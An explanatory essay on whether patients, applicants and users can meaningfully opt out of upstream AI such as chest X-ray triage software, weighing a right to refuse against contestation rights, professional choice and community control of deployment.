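# Can people opt out of AI that is built into infrastructure?

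## How AI comes to act before any person does

Hospitals, online platforms and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) early in their work to rank, route, screen out or score cases. This is upstream AI, meaning AI that acts on a case before any person does. A professional usually still signs the result, so the organisation can say that it has a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in the decision before it takes effect. Some patients, users and applicants would still prefer to have no AI used on their case, and an opt-out is a request for that. How much an opt-out can achieve depends a good deal on what the software has already done when someone opens the file.

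In Glasgow, a family doctor can refer a patient for a chest X-ray at one of nine hospitals in the local board of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Within 30 seconds of the exposure, a program called qXR, made by Qure.ai, checks the image for signs of lung cancer. If it finds any, it flags the scan so that a radiologist reads it early. Otherwise, the scan stays on the worklist, the queue of cases waiting to be read, and moves back each time a flagged scan goes ahead of it. A radiologist eventually reads every scan.

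Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, held focus groups with eight patients whose X-rays had gone through this process. None of them had known about the software until a letter about the research arrived, so they had no chance to refuse it. They were not much troubled and saw no need to tell patients about the software, but they did not want it working without a clinician. Eight volunteers are a small sample for a board that takes more than 76,000 outpatient chest X-rays a year.

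### Ordering, routing, filtering and scoring

In Glasgow, software performed triage, meaning it changed the order in which people saw cases without removing any. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, once in order of arrival and once in an order set by software that graded each image as critical, urgent, non-urgent or normal. In order of arrival, urgency made no significant difference to when a report was ready. In the software's order, the median critical X-ray had its report 19 minutes into the reading session and the median normal one after 64. Every category sped up because the second session also included a tool that drafted reports, and the study's design cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the new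 order. But normal reports were the quickest to write, so the gap between 19 and 64 minutes must come from the order. The researchers add that normal scans might wait longer in a department with fewer radiologists.

An AI triage tool's sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of scans without the condition that it leaves unflagged. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 triage devices for medical images. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, by FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), averages the figures for 12 that look for a blocked large artery in the brain, and finds 92% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Suppose 125 of 1,000 scans show such a blockage, the prevalence used in the paper. The average device would flag about 115 of them, along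 with about 75 of the 875 scans with no blockage. About 190 scans would then go to the front of the queue, two in five of them by mistake, and the ten patients whose blockages the device missed would wait behind them.

Routing sends cases to different kinds of handling. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI arm of a large Swedish trial, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10; one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, at the same specificity. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers, so routing alone may not explain the gain. The result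 is good for patients, and it is a reason not to treat upstream AI as harmful by definition. Still, a woman whose mammogram scored 9 had one reader instead of the usual two, and the radiologist who signed her report did not make that choice.

A filter determines which cases a person sees. On a social platform, software may take down a post seconds after the user uploads it, or let it through, and send only doubtful posts to a moderator. The moderator may judge those carefully but has no influence on the rest. Under American medical device law, triage software does not filter cases this way. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, describes a device that "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the official text in the Federal Register (2020) keeps ordinary care as the default for all cases.

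Scoring attaches a number or a mark to a case. A lender's software, for example, estimates the risk of default from a loan application, and the estimate is already in the file when the loan officer opens it. With a cut-off, a score can also filter or route cases, as in the Swedish trial. Even when it does neither, it can change how a professional examines the case. One Glasgow radiologist told Steel and colleagues about seeking a second opinion on X-rays of young people only because the software had marked an abnormality near the centre of the chest. Without the mark, the radiologist "would have called it normal and just carried on". In Singapore, radiologists were plainly checking the software's findings, since they struck out at least one in 47% of X-rays and added one that it had missed in 3%. The difference might mean that people reject what is on the screen more readily than they notice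 what is absent, or only that the software reports too many findings and seldom misses any. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

Some organisations try to protect professionals' judgement by controlling when they see the AI's output. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NHS England programme in which human readers of chest scans had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's. This keeps the AI's marks and scores from influencing the reader's assessment, but it doesn't address prioritisation, one of the tools' main functions, because the order of the worklist takes effect before the reader opens anything.

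### Why this AI counts as infrastructure

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star gave the standard account of infrastructure in the social study of technology. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, ask *when* something is an infrastructure, and answer that it depends on how people relate to it in practice. Star lists several features of infrastructure, including that it sits inside other structures, reaches beyond a single event or site, supports tasks invisibly and carries the inertia of what people installed before. Star's later example, summarised in *notes on susan leigh stars the ethnography of infrastructure* (2020), is a staircase, which most people climb without a thought but which is a barrier to a wheelchair user. A person who wants to refuse upstream AI is in a somewhat similar position, facing a system that works smoothly for everyone who goes along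 with it.

The Glasgow patients did not know about qXR, which is a fair example of how invisible these tools can be. Many hospitals end up with the same tool because of the way institutions buy them. In 2023 NHS England put £21 million into AI for chest diagnostics across 12 regional imaging networks, which covered 66 hospital trusts. Each network chose its tool, and every trust in the network then had to use it. In the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied, 16 suppliers bid and two won. A patient who dislikes the software at one hospital is therefore quite likely to encounter it at another.

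Such systems are slow to install, which is part of why they are hard to remove. The networks expected to have contracts by November 2023, but the three that Ramsay and colleagues followed most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024. By June 2025 the tools were running in 43 of the 66 trusts. Staff had to connect the software to local imaging systems, train its users and take it through each trust's governance. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), an analysis of business software in general, lock-in usually comes from money already spent on set-up and training, and from routines built around one vendor's product.

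Hospitals do drop AI tools, though. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* quotes the information chief of Mahaska Health, a one-hospital system in Iowa that gave up its "isolated, bolt-on AI pilots". These tools had not proved their value in real clinical workflows, so they had hardly become infrastructure in Star's sense. Removing a system also does not always restore the earlier state. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a retired system can keep influencing behaviour and decisions.

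Single functions may be much easier to turn off than whole systems. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a trial in which five English trusts switched prioritisation by the AI tool qXR on or off on randomly chosen days. Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a follow-up CT scan stayed at 53 days, and time to diagnosis did not differ significantly, so they advise against using prioritisation for these patients. Prioritisation is more useful for urgent conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites one deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. In the English trial, prioritisation could be switched off, but the hospital controlled the switch, which applied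 to all of a day's patients at once.

### Five things "opting out" can mean

Notices in the English radiology departments explained how to opt out of the trial, and one person did. This is weak evidence that everyone else was content, because many may never have read the notices, and opting out of the study did not necessarily mean opting out of the software. "Opting out" can refer to at least five different requests, and for a chest X-ray, each would require the hospital to do something different.

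The simplest way to opt out is to leave the service. The patient declines the X-ray or looks for a hospital without the software. The hospital doesn't have to change anything, but the patient may miss an early cancer diagnosis. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, makes the same complaint about smartphones, since people who go without them protect their data but lose touch with their community. Kane considers that a false choice, a description that seems, if anything, too mild for a medical test.

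Others want to stay but keep their data away from the AI. In the English trial, the hospital removed direct identifiers from each image, sent it to qXR in the cloud and received it back with marks. Staff would have to record a refusal before taking the X-ray, because in Glasgow the analysis finishes within half a minute. The imaging system would also need a way to hold back one patient's image. Kane doubts that switching off data collection in consumer apps achieves much, since companies can get the missing data from other apps. A hospital is better placed to honour a refusal, but the image it holds back would join the worklist without a flag from the AI.

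A patient may care less about where the image goes than about how the results affect their care, and ask the hospital not to use the AI's output in their case. The software could still run, but nobody could act on its flag and the radiologist could not see its marks. The English trial only partly met these conditions on its "off" days, because it stopped prioritisation but still gave the marked-up image to the person writing the report. If a hospital turned off only the priority alert and told patients that it was not using AI on their scans, that statement would be false.

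A patient might also ask for a person to redo the result. Meaningful human review requires a trained person who examines the underlying evidence, in this case the X-ray itself, and has the power to change the result. The hospital might reply that a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but whether that is enough depends on what the radiologist looks at. A second radiologist who reads the image without the marks would meet the standard, though this would take more reading time. If the scan waited days for its first reading, a second reading cannot undo that delay.

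The last request is to be free of the effects of AI used on everyone else. If the hospital keeps one patient's X-ray away from qXR, other patients' flagged scans still go ahead of it. To remove that effect, the hospital would have to stop prioritising for everybody, as the English trusts did on their "off" days, and other patients would lose any benefit they get from the flag. One patient cannot reasonably make that decision for everyone by filling in a form, so some people think individuals should not decide the matter at all.

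### Where the views part

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the regulator's choice as one between an opt-out and strong safeguards. The wider debate has three main positions. Supporters of a right to refuse think people should be able to keep AI out of their own case and have a human handle it. Others would keep the AI and rely on professionals who can review and change its results or decline to use it. Supporters of public control, including Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, want affected communities to govern these systems together, because individual rights to an explanation or a challenge mostly concern a system's outputs and leave its aims for others to decide.

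Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact and definition. One is whether refusal undoes the effect a person objects to. If a patient refuses AI review of a scan and the scan lands in the same place in the queue as an unflagged one, or further back, the right to refuse loses much of its point, at least for triage. Another is whether upstream scoring counts as deciding. A lender can say that its loan officer decides and the software only provides information, but how far that argument succeeds depends on the statute.

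The right to refuse also requires a human path, which is a way of handling a case from start to finish in which no AI output affects its order, selection or result. An organisation that has rebuilt its routines around AI may no longer have the staff or the practice to run one. Those who rely on professionals face a separate problem, because later review may not repair earlier filtering. A reviewer can correct a wrong decision about a case they receive, but it is much less clear what they can do about cases that never reached them.

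## The case for a right to refuse

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI, and much of the later debate refers back to them. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) restates this as a right to withdraw from AI diagnostics and insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis or treatment plan. The right is fairly narrow and does not extend to every piece of equipment with AI in it. Of the five kinds of opt-out, it comes closest to asking the hospital not to use the AI's output in one's own case.

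### Ploug and Holm's argument

*The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support* summarizes their grounds as the physician's specific role, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and the effect these systems may have on future health care. The physician matters because patients seldom arrive with settled preferences. Someone choosing between an operation and years of monitoring usually works out what they want by talking to a doctor, and if software has already picked the treatment, the conversation starts from that choice. This argument is somewhat weaker now than in 2020, because diagnostic AI then could not discuss a patient's values and today's chatbots can. It is also stronger against AI that plans treatment than against AI that sorts X-rays.

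Ploug and Holm's example of bias is a widely used algorithm that helped select patients for a programme of extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. No patient could have seen this bias from their own case. Such opacity gives people a reason to avoid a system, because they cannot check whether it works for someone like them. But this algorithm was upstream AI, and a Black patient who refused to be scored would presumably have stayed out of the programme, unless someone was also choosing patients by hand.

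Ploug and Holm now think the best justification is political, because patients are also citizens who may have concerns about the place of AI in future society and should be able to act on them. They require these concerns to be rational and to meet the standard of public reason, which means roughly that other citizens could take them seriously whatever their own creed. It is hard to see who would check this. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that patients in Britain can refuse treatment for any reason. A hospital that examined people's reasons for refusing AI would soon be judging their politics or religion. The right would probably be easier to run, and no harder to defend, if it rested simply on respect for people's choices.

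The 2023 paper adds an argument from self-protection:

- No diagnostic AI will be perfectly accurate in practice, because training data contain errors and patients' records are incomplete.
- It would be wrong to hold a system back until it is perfect. Hospitals may ethically start using one when it is at least as good as the average physician.
- So even a well-regulated system will harm some patients.
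- People have a right to protect themselves from harm, and regulation should give them the means to do so.

The argument is valid, but it applies to physicians too, who also misdiagnose people. If the software is about as accurate as the doctor, a patient who refuses it faces about the same risk of error. The argument is stronger when a patient has reason to expect worse than average results from the software. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* about people from groups that are scarce in the data used to build or test a system. For them, refusal may be a sensible response to the lack of evidence about how well the system works for people like them.

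Ploug and Holm have their own doubts about refusal. Refusing spares one patient the consequences of a biased system but does not correct the bias. It also means giving up any benefits the system has, and as those grow, people may stop using the right, much as they agree to consent forms out of habit to get access to what they want. The Swedish mammography trial, in which screening with AI caught more cancers, suggests that refusing already means losing a benefit in some places.

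For these reasons they prefer a right to an independent second opinion, which they think another AI system could supply. That would help a patient who fears a wrong diagnosis, but not one who objects to AI as such. Neither author has abandoned refusal, however. Holm (2024) lists it alongside the second opinion in slides for a talk in Basel. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports a later commentary, led by Ploug, that calls for a right to give or withdraw consent.

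### The doctor's other tools

Patients do not normally choose what their doctors work with, and some think they shouldn't. For *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 stroke survivors, relatives and health professionals in Germany and Switzerland. "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers," one survivor said. He thought that doctors must be free to choose their procedures and that patients should have no say. But he was not enthusiastic about technology. In the same interview he complained of too much faith in data, and imagined a future patient in a sterile room who sees a human being once a day if he is lucky.

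A related objection is that doctors decide how to process a sample and which tests to run. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it unclear whether a patient's right to refuse treatment would cover refusing AI analysis of a tissue slide. *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support* adds that patients generally have no right to outdated procedures, so if AI proves safe and effective, a patient who wants to do without it will need a good reason.

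Temsah and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They accept that patients have no clearly established claim over the tools a clinician uses to reason. But they think an LLM is more like a trainee who takes part in an operation than like the doctor's computer. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who plays a meaningful part in their care, and software can play such a part without being a treatment. Unlike a doctor's textbooks, it may also send patients' records to an outside company or shape an important decision with little human oversight.

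This is a fair reply, though it doesn't cover every case. Hospitals already use programs that produce findings about individual patients, and nobody offers a choice. One clinician in the stroke study admitted never checking the output of a program that monitors patients for irregular heart rhythms, and having no way to check it. The clinician seems to have tolerated this because they knew of no case in which the program had missed one. On that view, the case for refusal is strongest when a tool has no such record, or none for patients of a particular kind, and it should weaken as the evidence comes in. The political ground for refusal would not weaken in the same way, because a person can accept that the software is accurate and still oppose the kind of health service it belongs to.

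### A right that European patients do not have

European law does not currently give patients the right that Ploug and Holm describe. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) finds no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions in European Union law, Council of Europe instruments or the core patients' rights of the member states. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not those made with medical devices. The older right to physical integrity lets a patient refuse an operation by an autonomous robot or a partly automated diagnosis, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide a human clinician or a treatment without AI instead.

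Van Kolfschooten proposes a remedy based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which contains a general right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Van Kolfschooten would interpret that right in light of the values behind patients' rights, such as autonomy and dignity. Automated medical decisions would remain legal, but with conditions and safeguards. One practical advantage is that data protection authorities already exist, hospitals have data protection officers, and the GDPR requires organisations to give people workable means of exercising their rights.

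The word "solely" is a difficulty because a doctor still takes part in most medical decisions that involve AI. Van Kolfschooten answers that the doctor's part has to be meaningful, and whether it is may vary from case to case. But even where the right applies, it brings in a human only at the end. A patient could ask a doctor to reconsider an AI's recommendation for cancer treatment, but by then the AI would have processed the patient's data and any delay in diagnosis would have happened. In effect, patients would gain a right to have a person redo the result but, as van Kolfschooten acknowledges, no right to a human decision in place of an automated one.

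Some people want that, and Van Kolfschooten gives several reasons, not all of which depend on who is more accurate. A decision by a person may keep patients from feeling reduced to numbers. It can sustain the trust that brings people to a doctor, and it leaves room for empathy, which affects how well patients do. A doctor can also notice when a general rule fits a particular patient badly, for instance because cardiac arrest symptoms differ between men and women.

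Patients also want someone to answer for mistakes. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) asked 51 men with prostate cancer in Liège, Belgium, about a hypothetical tool to help decide who needs a biopsy. Twenty-three would use it, 23 were unsure and five would not. Among those who were unsure or unwilling, 52% rated the loss of human connection a high concern, the largest share for any concern, and 48% gave that rating to errors and who is accountable for them. "There has to be a physician behind it," one patient said in a follow-up interview.

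However, a physician can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A hospital could satisfy that patient by naming a responsible doctor and still use AI at every step. Those who want a person to decide are asking for more, and a doctor's signature may not ensure it. Van Kolfschooten cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists at every level of experience relied too heavily on the AI's suggestions. If that is common, a right to a human decision would have to mean a decision the doctor makes without seeing the AI's output.

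### What patients say they want

Large majorities of patients want to know about AI in their care and to have a say in it. *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, by Briody, Singh and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,041 radiology patients in Dublin, 96% of whom wanted to know if AI was used to interpret their images. Most also wanted the hospital to ask for their consent, with 53.4% preferring written consent and 33.6% verbal. The researchers gave out the questionnaire in the waiting areas of Beaumont Hospital between July 2024 and April 2025, according to Morton, in *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader*. About two thirds of the patients would let a radiologist and AI read their images together, but only 20.4% would accept AI alone. Even if the AI were more accurate, 67.2% would prefer a radiologist.

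These answers concern notice and consent, although asking for consent makes little sense unless the patient can say no. They may also reveal little about patients' views of upstream AI. Briody told Silverberg, who was writing for the Radiological Society of North America, that the demand for written consent was a surprise and might reflect a fear that AI would read scans on its own without patients' approval. Software that only reorders a worklist does not do that. AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* notes that the team wants research on whether attitudes differ when AI triages radiology requests. The eight Glasgow patients, whose X-rays had actually gone through triage software, saw no need to be told.

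In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 226 outpatients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at one centre in Alabama. When asked whether patients should have the right to opt out of medical AI even if doctors believe it is helpful, 204 of the 224 who answered said yes, 18 were unsure and two said no. Yet most apparently had little wish to use that right themselves, since 194 of 225 would want AI used in their own care if it could detect diseases that would otherwise go unnoticed.

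The wording of the question may partly explain the lopsided result of 204 to two. The "yes" option read "patients deserve the right to opt-out", which is difficult to disagree with. The question did not specify what opting out would involve, so it could have meant any of the five requests, and 67.4% of respondents said they had little or no knowledge of AI in medicine. The researchers did not count the people who declined to take part. Most importantly, respondents did not have to weigh refusal against any drawback, such as waiting until next month for a scan without AI or accepting a higher chance that a radiologist would miss something. The Dublin survey also left out such trade-offs, and its respondents were mostly white Irish people who could fill in a form in English.

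Surveys like these are decent evidence that patients dislike having no say. But hospitals can't use them to predict how many people would refuse, or how long a delay they would accept to do so. The single opt-out in the English trial of X-ray prioritisation isn't enough to answer those questions either. Low numbers wouldn't defeat the argument for a right to refuse, because such a right exists mainly for the few people who would use it.

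### Refusing advice and refusing a queue

Supporters say a right to refuse AI depends on patients having an alternative. Yu (2026) writes in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* that the right "is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists", and Van Kolfschooten agrees that it would otherwise be useless in practice. One respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* also wanted the alternative to be "equally available", and another asked what would happen if radiologists lost the skill of reporting scans by hand.

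Temsah and colleagues distinguish refusing AI from demanding human-only care, whereas Holm's slides treat them as a single right to "refuse AI involvement / receive 'human only' care". A patient who wants to keep an AI out of their care is asking the hospital not to do something, and that claim can be strong, especially where privacy is at stake. Human-only care requires staff, time and equipment, and Temsah and colleagues doubt that hospitals must always maintain a parallel service. But if refusal means little without an alternative, and the hospital need not provide one, the right depends on what the hospital happens to have available.

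How much of an alternative a patient needs depends on what the AI does. If a doctor uses an LLM to suggest possible diagnoses and the patient objects, the doctor can continue without it, though the work may be slower and the doctor may overlook something. Refusing an AI that filters images requires more. Van Kolfschooten describes systems that classify images and show a doctor the original only in borderline cases. A patient who refuses such a system needs a doctor to look at an image that might otherwise never have reached one. This takes somebody's time but doesn't affect other patients' results.

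A queue is different again, because a patient's place in it depends on everyone else's. The software has usually sorted the scans before the patient meets anyone who could honour a refusal. Ploug and Holm's right might not apply in Glasgow, where a physician still makes the diagnosis and the software affects only how soon. But a flag for suspected cancer is arguably a provisional diagnosis, in which case the right would cover the flag on the patient's own scan but not the flags on the scans ahead of it.

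Temsah and colleagues want clinicians to tell patients plainly which uses of AI they can avoid and which are part of routine systems. A hospital that uses AI to sort its worklist would have to tell patients that it can ignore the AI's flag on their own case but not the flags on other patients' cases.

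## The cases for review, professional choice or public control instead

One attraction of a right to contest AI decisions is that a patient having an X-ray can wait for the AI's result, keep any benefit, and object only if something seems wrong. Patients who refuse AI beforehand have to decide without knowing whether it would have helped. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban propose such a right for the United States, where most plans for regulating AI had aimed at whole systems, often before anyone used them. They would keep that kind of regulation and add an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something important.

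### Contesting a result

A person can refuse without giving a reason, but to contest a result they have to claim that it is wrong or unfair. The organisation then has to answer the claim and correct any mistake. Among the five kinds of opt-out, the closest to contesting is asking for a human to redo the result, but contesting gives the affected person a larger part, since they can supply facts that the software never had. Contesting can also help other people. Ploug and Holm conceded that refusing a biased system does not correct it, whereas Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that challenges to government decisions can expose errors throughout a system.

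A right to complain is of little use without a procedure. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reports that Kaminski and Urban's version of such a procedure requires meaningful notice and explanation, an opportunity for human review and a way to correct mistakes. It also describes a sequence of steps from Lyons and colleagues. After the system makes a decision, the organisation tells the person about it, says that they can contest it and explains the reasons. The person then needs a way to lodge a challenge, which starts the review. Before any of this, someone has to decide which decisions can be challenged, who can challenge them, who is accountable for the result and what kind of review applies.

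Legislators can write such details into law in advance, with deadlines for complaints and replies, which Kaminski and Urban call a contestation rule. Or they can declare that people may contest decisions and let others work out how, which Kaminski and Urban call a contestation standard. They also distinguish procedural rights, which provide only a process, from substantive rights, which give people grounds on which to win. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of contest. A hospital could satisfy a purely procedural right by reading every complaint about its triage software and rejecting them all. With a substantive right, a patient might win by showing that the software had analysed somebody else's scan. The GDPR's right to contest seems closer to a standard, since *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) notes that such laws often lack operational clarity. California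 and Colorado have since provided for review of some automated decisions.

Even a good explanation of a decision may not be enough to win a challenge to it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who knows that the reason for a decision was their risk score of 0.73, but cannot check the score or compare it with the scores of similar people. Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithms. Of the 120 that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none.

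Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects selection, because the figures cover only disputes that reached a court, regulator or other formal process. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access to evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and those people probably had stronger cases anyway. The result is still a reason to be wary of explanations that nobody can check.

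Stewart proposes, as a remedy, a right to rerun the system with altered inputs and see whether the result changes. A loan applicant could find out whether a wrong income figure caused a refusal, and the lender would not have to reveal how its model works. A patient in a queue would learn less. The test might show what would have led the system to flag the patient's scan, but the patient's place also depends on everyone else's scans.

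### A better machine instead of a human reviewer

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that a human reviewer is the right remedy. People choose an algorithm's training data and what it should predict, so every machine decision already involves people to some extent. For Huq, a right to a human decision therefore has a clear meaning only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified someone, which is very different from providing a human path.

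Huq takes the strongest example for such a right from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. The system had flagged her in error, but this emerged only when one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should have the help of such a person.

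Huq replies that a review procedure should be judged by all the mistakes that remain after it, including new ones. Suppose that software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and that reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong rejections but also 10% of the right ones. If they review every rejection, they correct 70 mistakes and make 90 new ones. If they review only appeals, the result depends on who appeals. The total would fall from 100 mistakes to 64 if 80 wrongly rejected and 200 rightly rejected applicants appealed, but it would rise to 116 if the numbers were 20 and 300.

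Huq expects appeals to go badly, partly because studies of reoffending have found that human overrides made predictions less accurate. Wealth and social class may also be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* applies this second point to the predicted grades that replaced cancelled school exams in 2020. If the predictions favoured wealthier schools, richer families would still be the most likely to appeal against low grades, and nobody would appeal against inflated ones.

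Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets common industry standards of performance. This is broader than the statistical sense of "well calibrated", which is that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. According to Psyche, auditors or an ombudsman would enforce the right, because individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

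Huq's argument is limited to public bodies that make large numbers of predictions, and it leaves out decisions with an ethical element. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle, and that automation gives too much weight to what can be measured. But they agree that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their objection is therefore a better reason to have people decide from the start than to have them check afterwards.

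Some automated systems are also so inaccurate that almost any reviewer would help. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS marked 40,195 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent, and Psyche reports that about 85% of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false, which is still a terrible error rate but roughly half as high.

### Delays that nobody hears about

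People cannot contest a delay or omission they never learn of. The Glasgow patients did not know about the triage software. If it had missed a tumour on one of their scans, the scan would have stayed in the queue, and the hospital would have had no decision to announce. Even prompt notice might come too late. Half the X-rays in the English trial had a report within two days without prioritisation, so a hospital would have very little time to settle a complaint about the order of the queue.

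People may also know the outcome without being able to see what was wrong with it. Stewart describes a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with iTutorGroup in 2023 for $365,000, after the company's hiring software had filtered out older applicants. An applicant could hardly have proved this from one rejection, but the agency did by comparing results across many applicants.

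Supporters of individual challenges can reply that Kaminski and Urban never meant them to replace the oversight of whole systems. Challenges could also come earlier. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes Marco Almada's proposal to let people contest a system's assumptions and design before it does any harm.

These are good replies, but they apply mainly to future patients. An audit will also find omissions only if the auditors look for them. In the earlier example of 1,000 brain scans, an auditor who checked only the flagged scans would find the false alarms but none of the ten patients whose blockages the software missed. To find those ten, someone would have to reread the unflagged scans or check what happened to the patients.

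### Leaving the choice to professionals

Some people who think patients should not choose their doctors' tools would leave decisions about using AI entirely to professionals. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* sets out this view most fully. It reports four online workshops with 31 people, including software developers, pathologists, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives. They discussed software used in a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects one to four million cells. A laboratory stains and scans the cells, and the software helps analyse the images so that pathologists have less to read.

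The pathologists and developers pointed out that hospitals do not currently tell patients how their slides are processed. They thought it odd to demand special information and choice just because AI is involved. "The NHS is not designed for choice," one participant said, and warned that a focus on choice could be unethical when the health service had more pressing problems. This view has some support in English common law, which gives patients no protected right to say how a laboratory should process their samples. The professionals who decide this also help to oversee how the NHS spends its limited resources.

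On this view, a refusal can harm other patients as well as the person who refuses, who may get a slower or less accurate answer. A pathologist who reads one sample without the software has less time for the rest. "We need to seriously consider the risks if AI is not used," another participant said. The harm to others depends on how many people refuse, which the workshops could not measure. If refusals were as rare as opt-outs from the English X-ray trial, other patients would hardly notice.

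Refusal is harder to defend when the software checks for fraud or safety risks. Someone who has invented an employer on a benefit claim has good reason to avoid software that might detect the lie, and a general right to refuse would help such people most. European law makes some allowance for this, since the GDPR, as Huq notes, does not apply to criminal and security investigations. But if staff can check claims by hand and detect as much fraud, honest people can refuse the software without making it easier for dishonest people to avoid detection. This objection to refusal therefore holds only if the manual check is weaker or there are too few staff to do it.

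If the institution decides, the people affected have no say, even where the institution gains most from overruling them. Critics of institutional choice can point to MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. The state imposes large penalties for such fraud, and its unemployment agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after it began using MiDAS. Because the agency profited from accusations that were mostly false, it had little financial reason to look for errors.

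A pathologist is in a different position because doctors owe their patients a duty of care, may be liable for mistakes and do not collect fines from the people they diagnose. The workshop participants agreed that responsibility should stay with human experts, and the study recommends that medical and professional bodies lead the discussion of each use of AI, with patient groups involved. This is a good defence of AI use by a pathologist who has chosen the tool and can set it aside.

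This is a weaker defence of a programme like NHS England's for chest scans, in which hospital trusts had to use whatever their network chose. A radiologist there who distrusted the tool may have had little more choice than the patient. Workshop participants also gave some weight to patients' wishes, and thought it might be unethical to leave people who do not trust AI with no other option.

### Putting deployment to the public

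If one patient's refusal cannot remove the effect of other patients' flags, perhaps no patient should decide alone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that when an algorithm ranks or connects people, fairness depends on the whole system of interactions, so nobody can assess it one prediction at a time. Supporters of public control respond that people who share the effects of an algorithm should also share the decision to deploy it.

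Mushkani and colleagues base their "Right to AI" on the work of Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should have a collective right to shape their city, instead of leaving it to experts and markets. They want communities to have similar power over the objectives of AI systems, the data they use and the risks they may impose. They argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that the public produced much of the data. They also argue that models trained on large datasets may miss the values of minorities, and that a few companies with control over information can narrow what everyone else believes. Their proposals include local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage cooperatively.

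For chest X-rays, a council of this kind might decide which findings should move a scan up the queue, how much longer other patients may wait as a result, and what evidence would make the hospital switch off the prioritisation. The English trial, in which prioritisation did not significantly change the time to diagnosis, would have given the hospital a reason to do so. A single patient could not have produced that evidence or acted on it for anyone else. Mushkani and colleagues recognise that a council might have no real power, and warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations invite people to take part and then ignore them.

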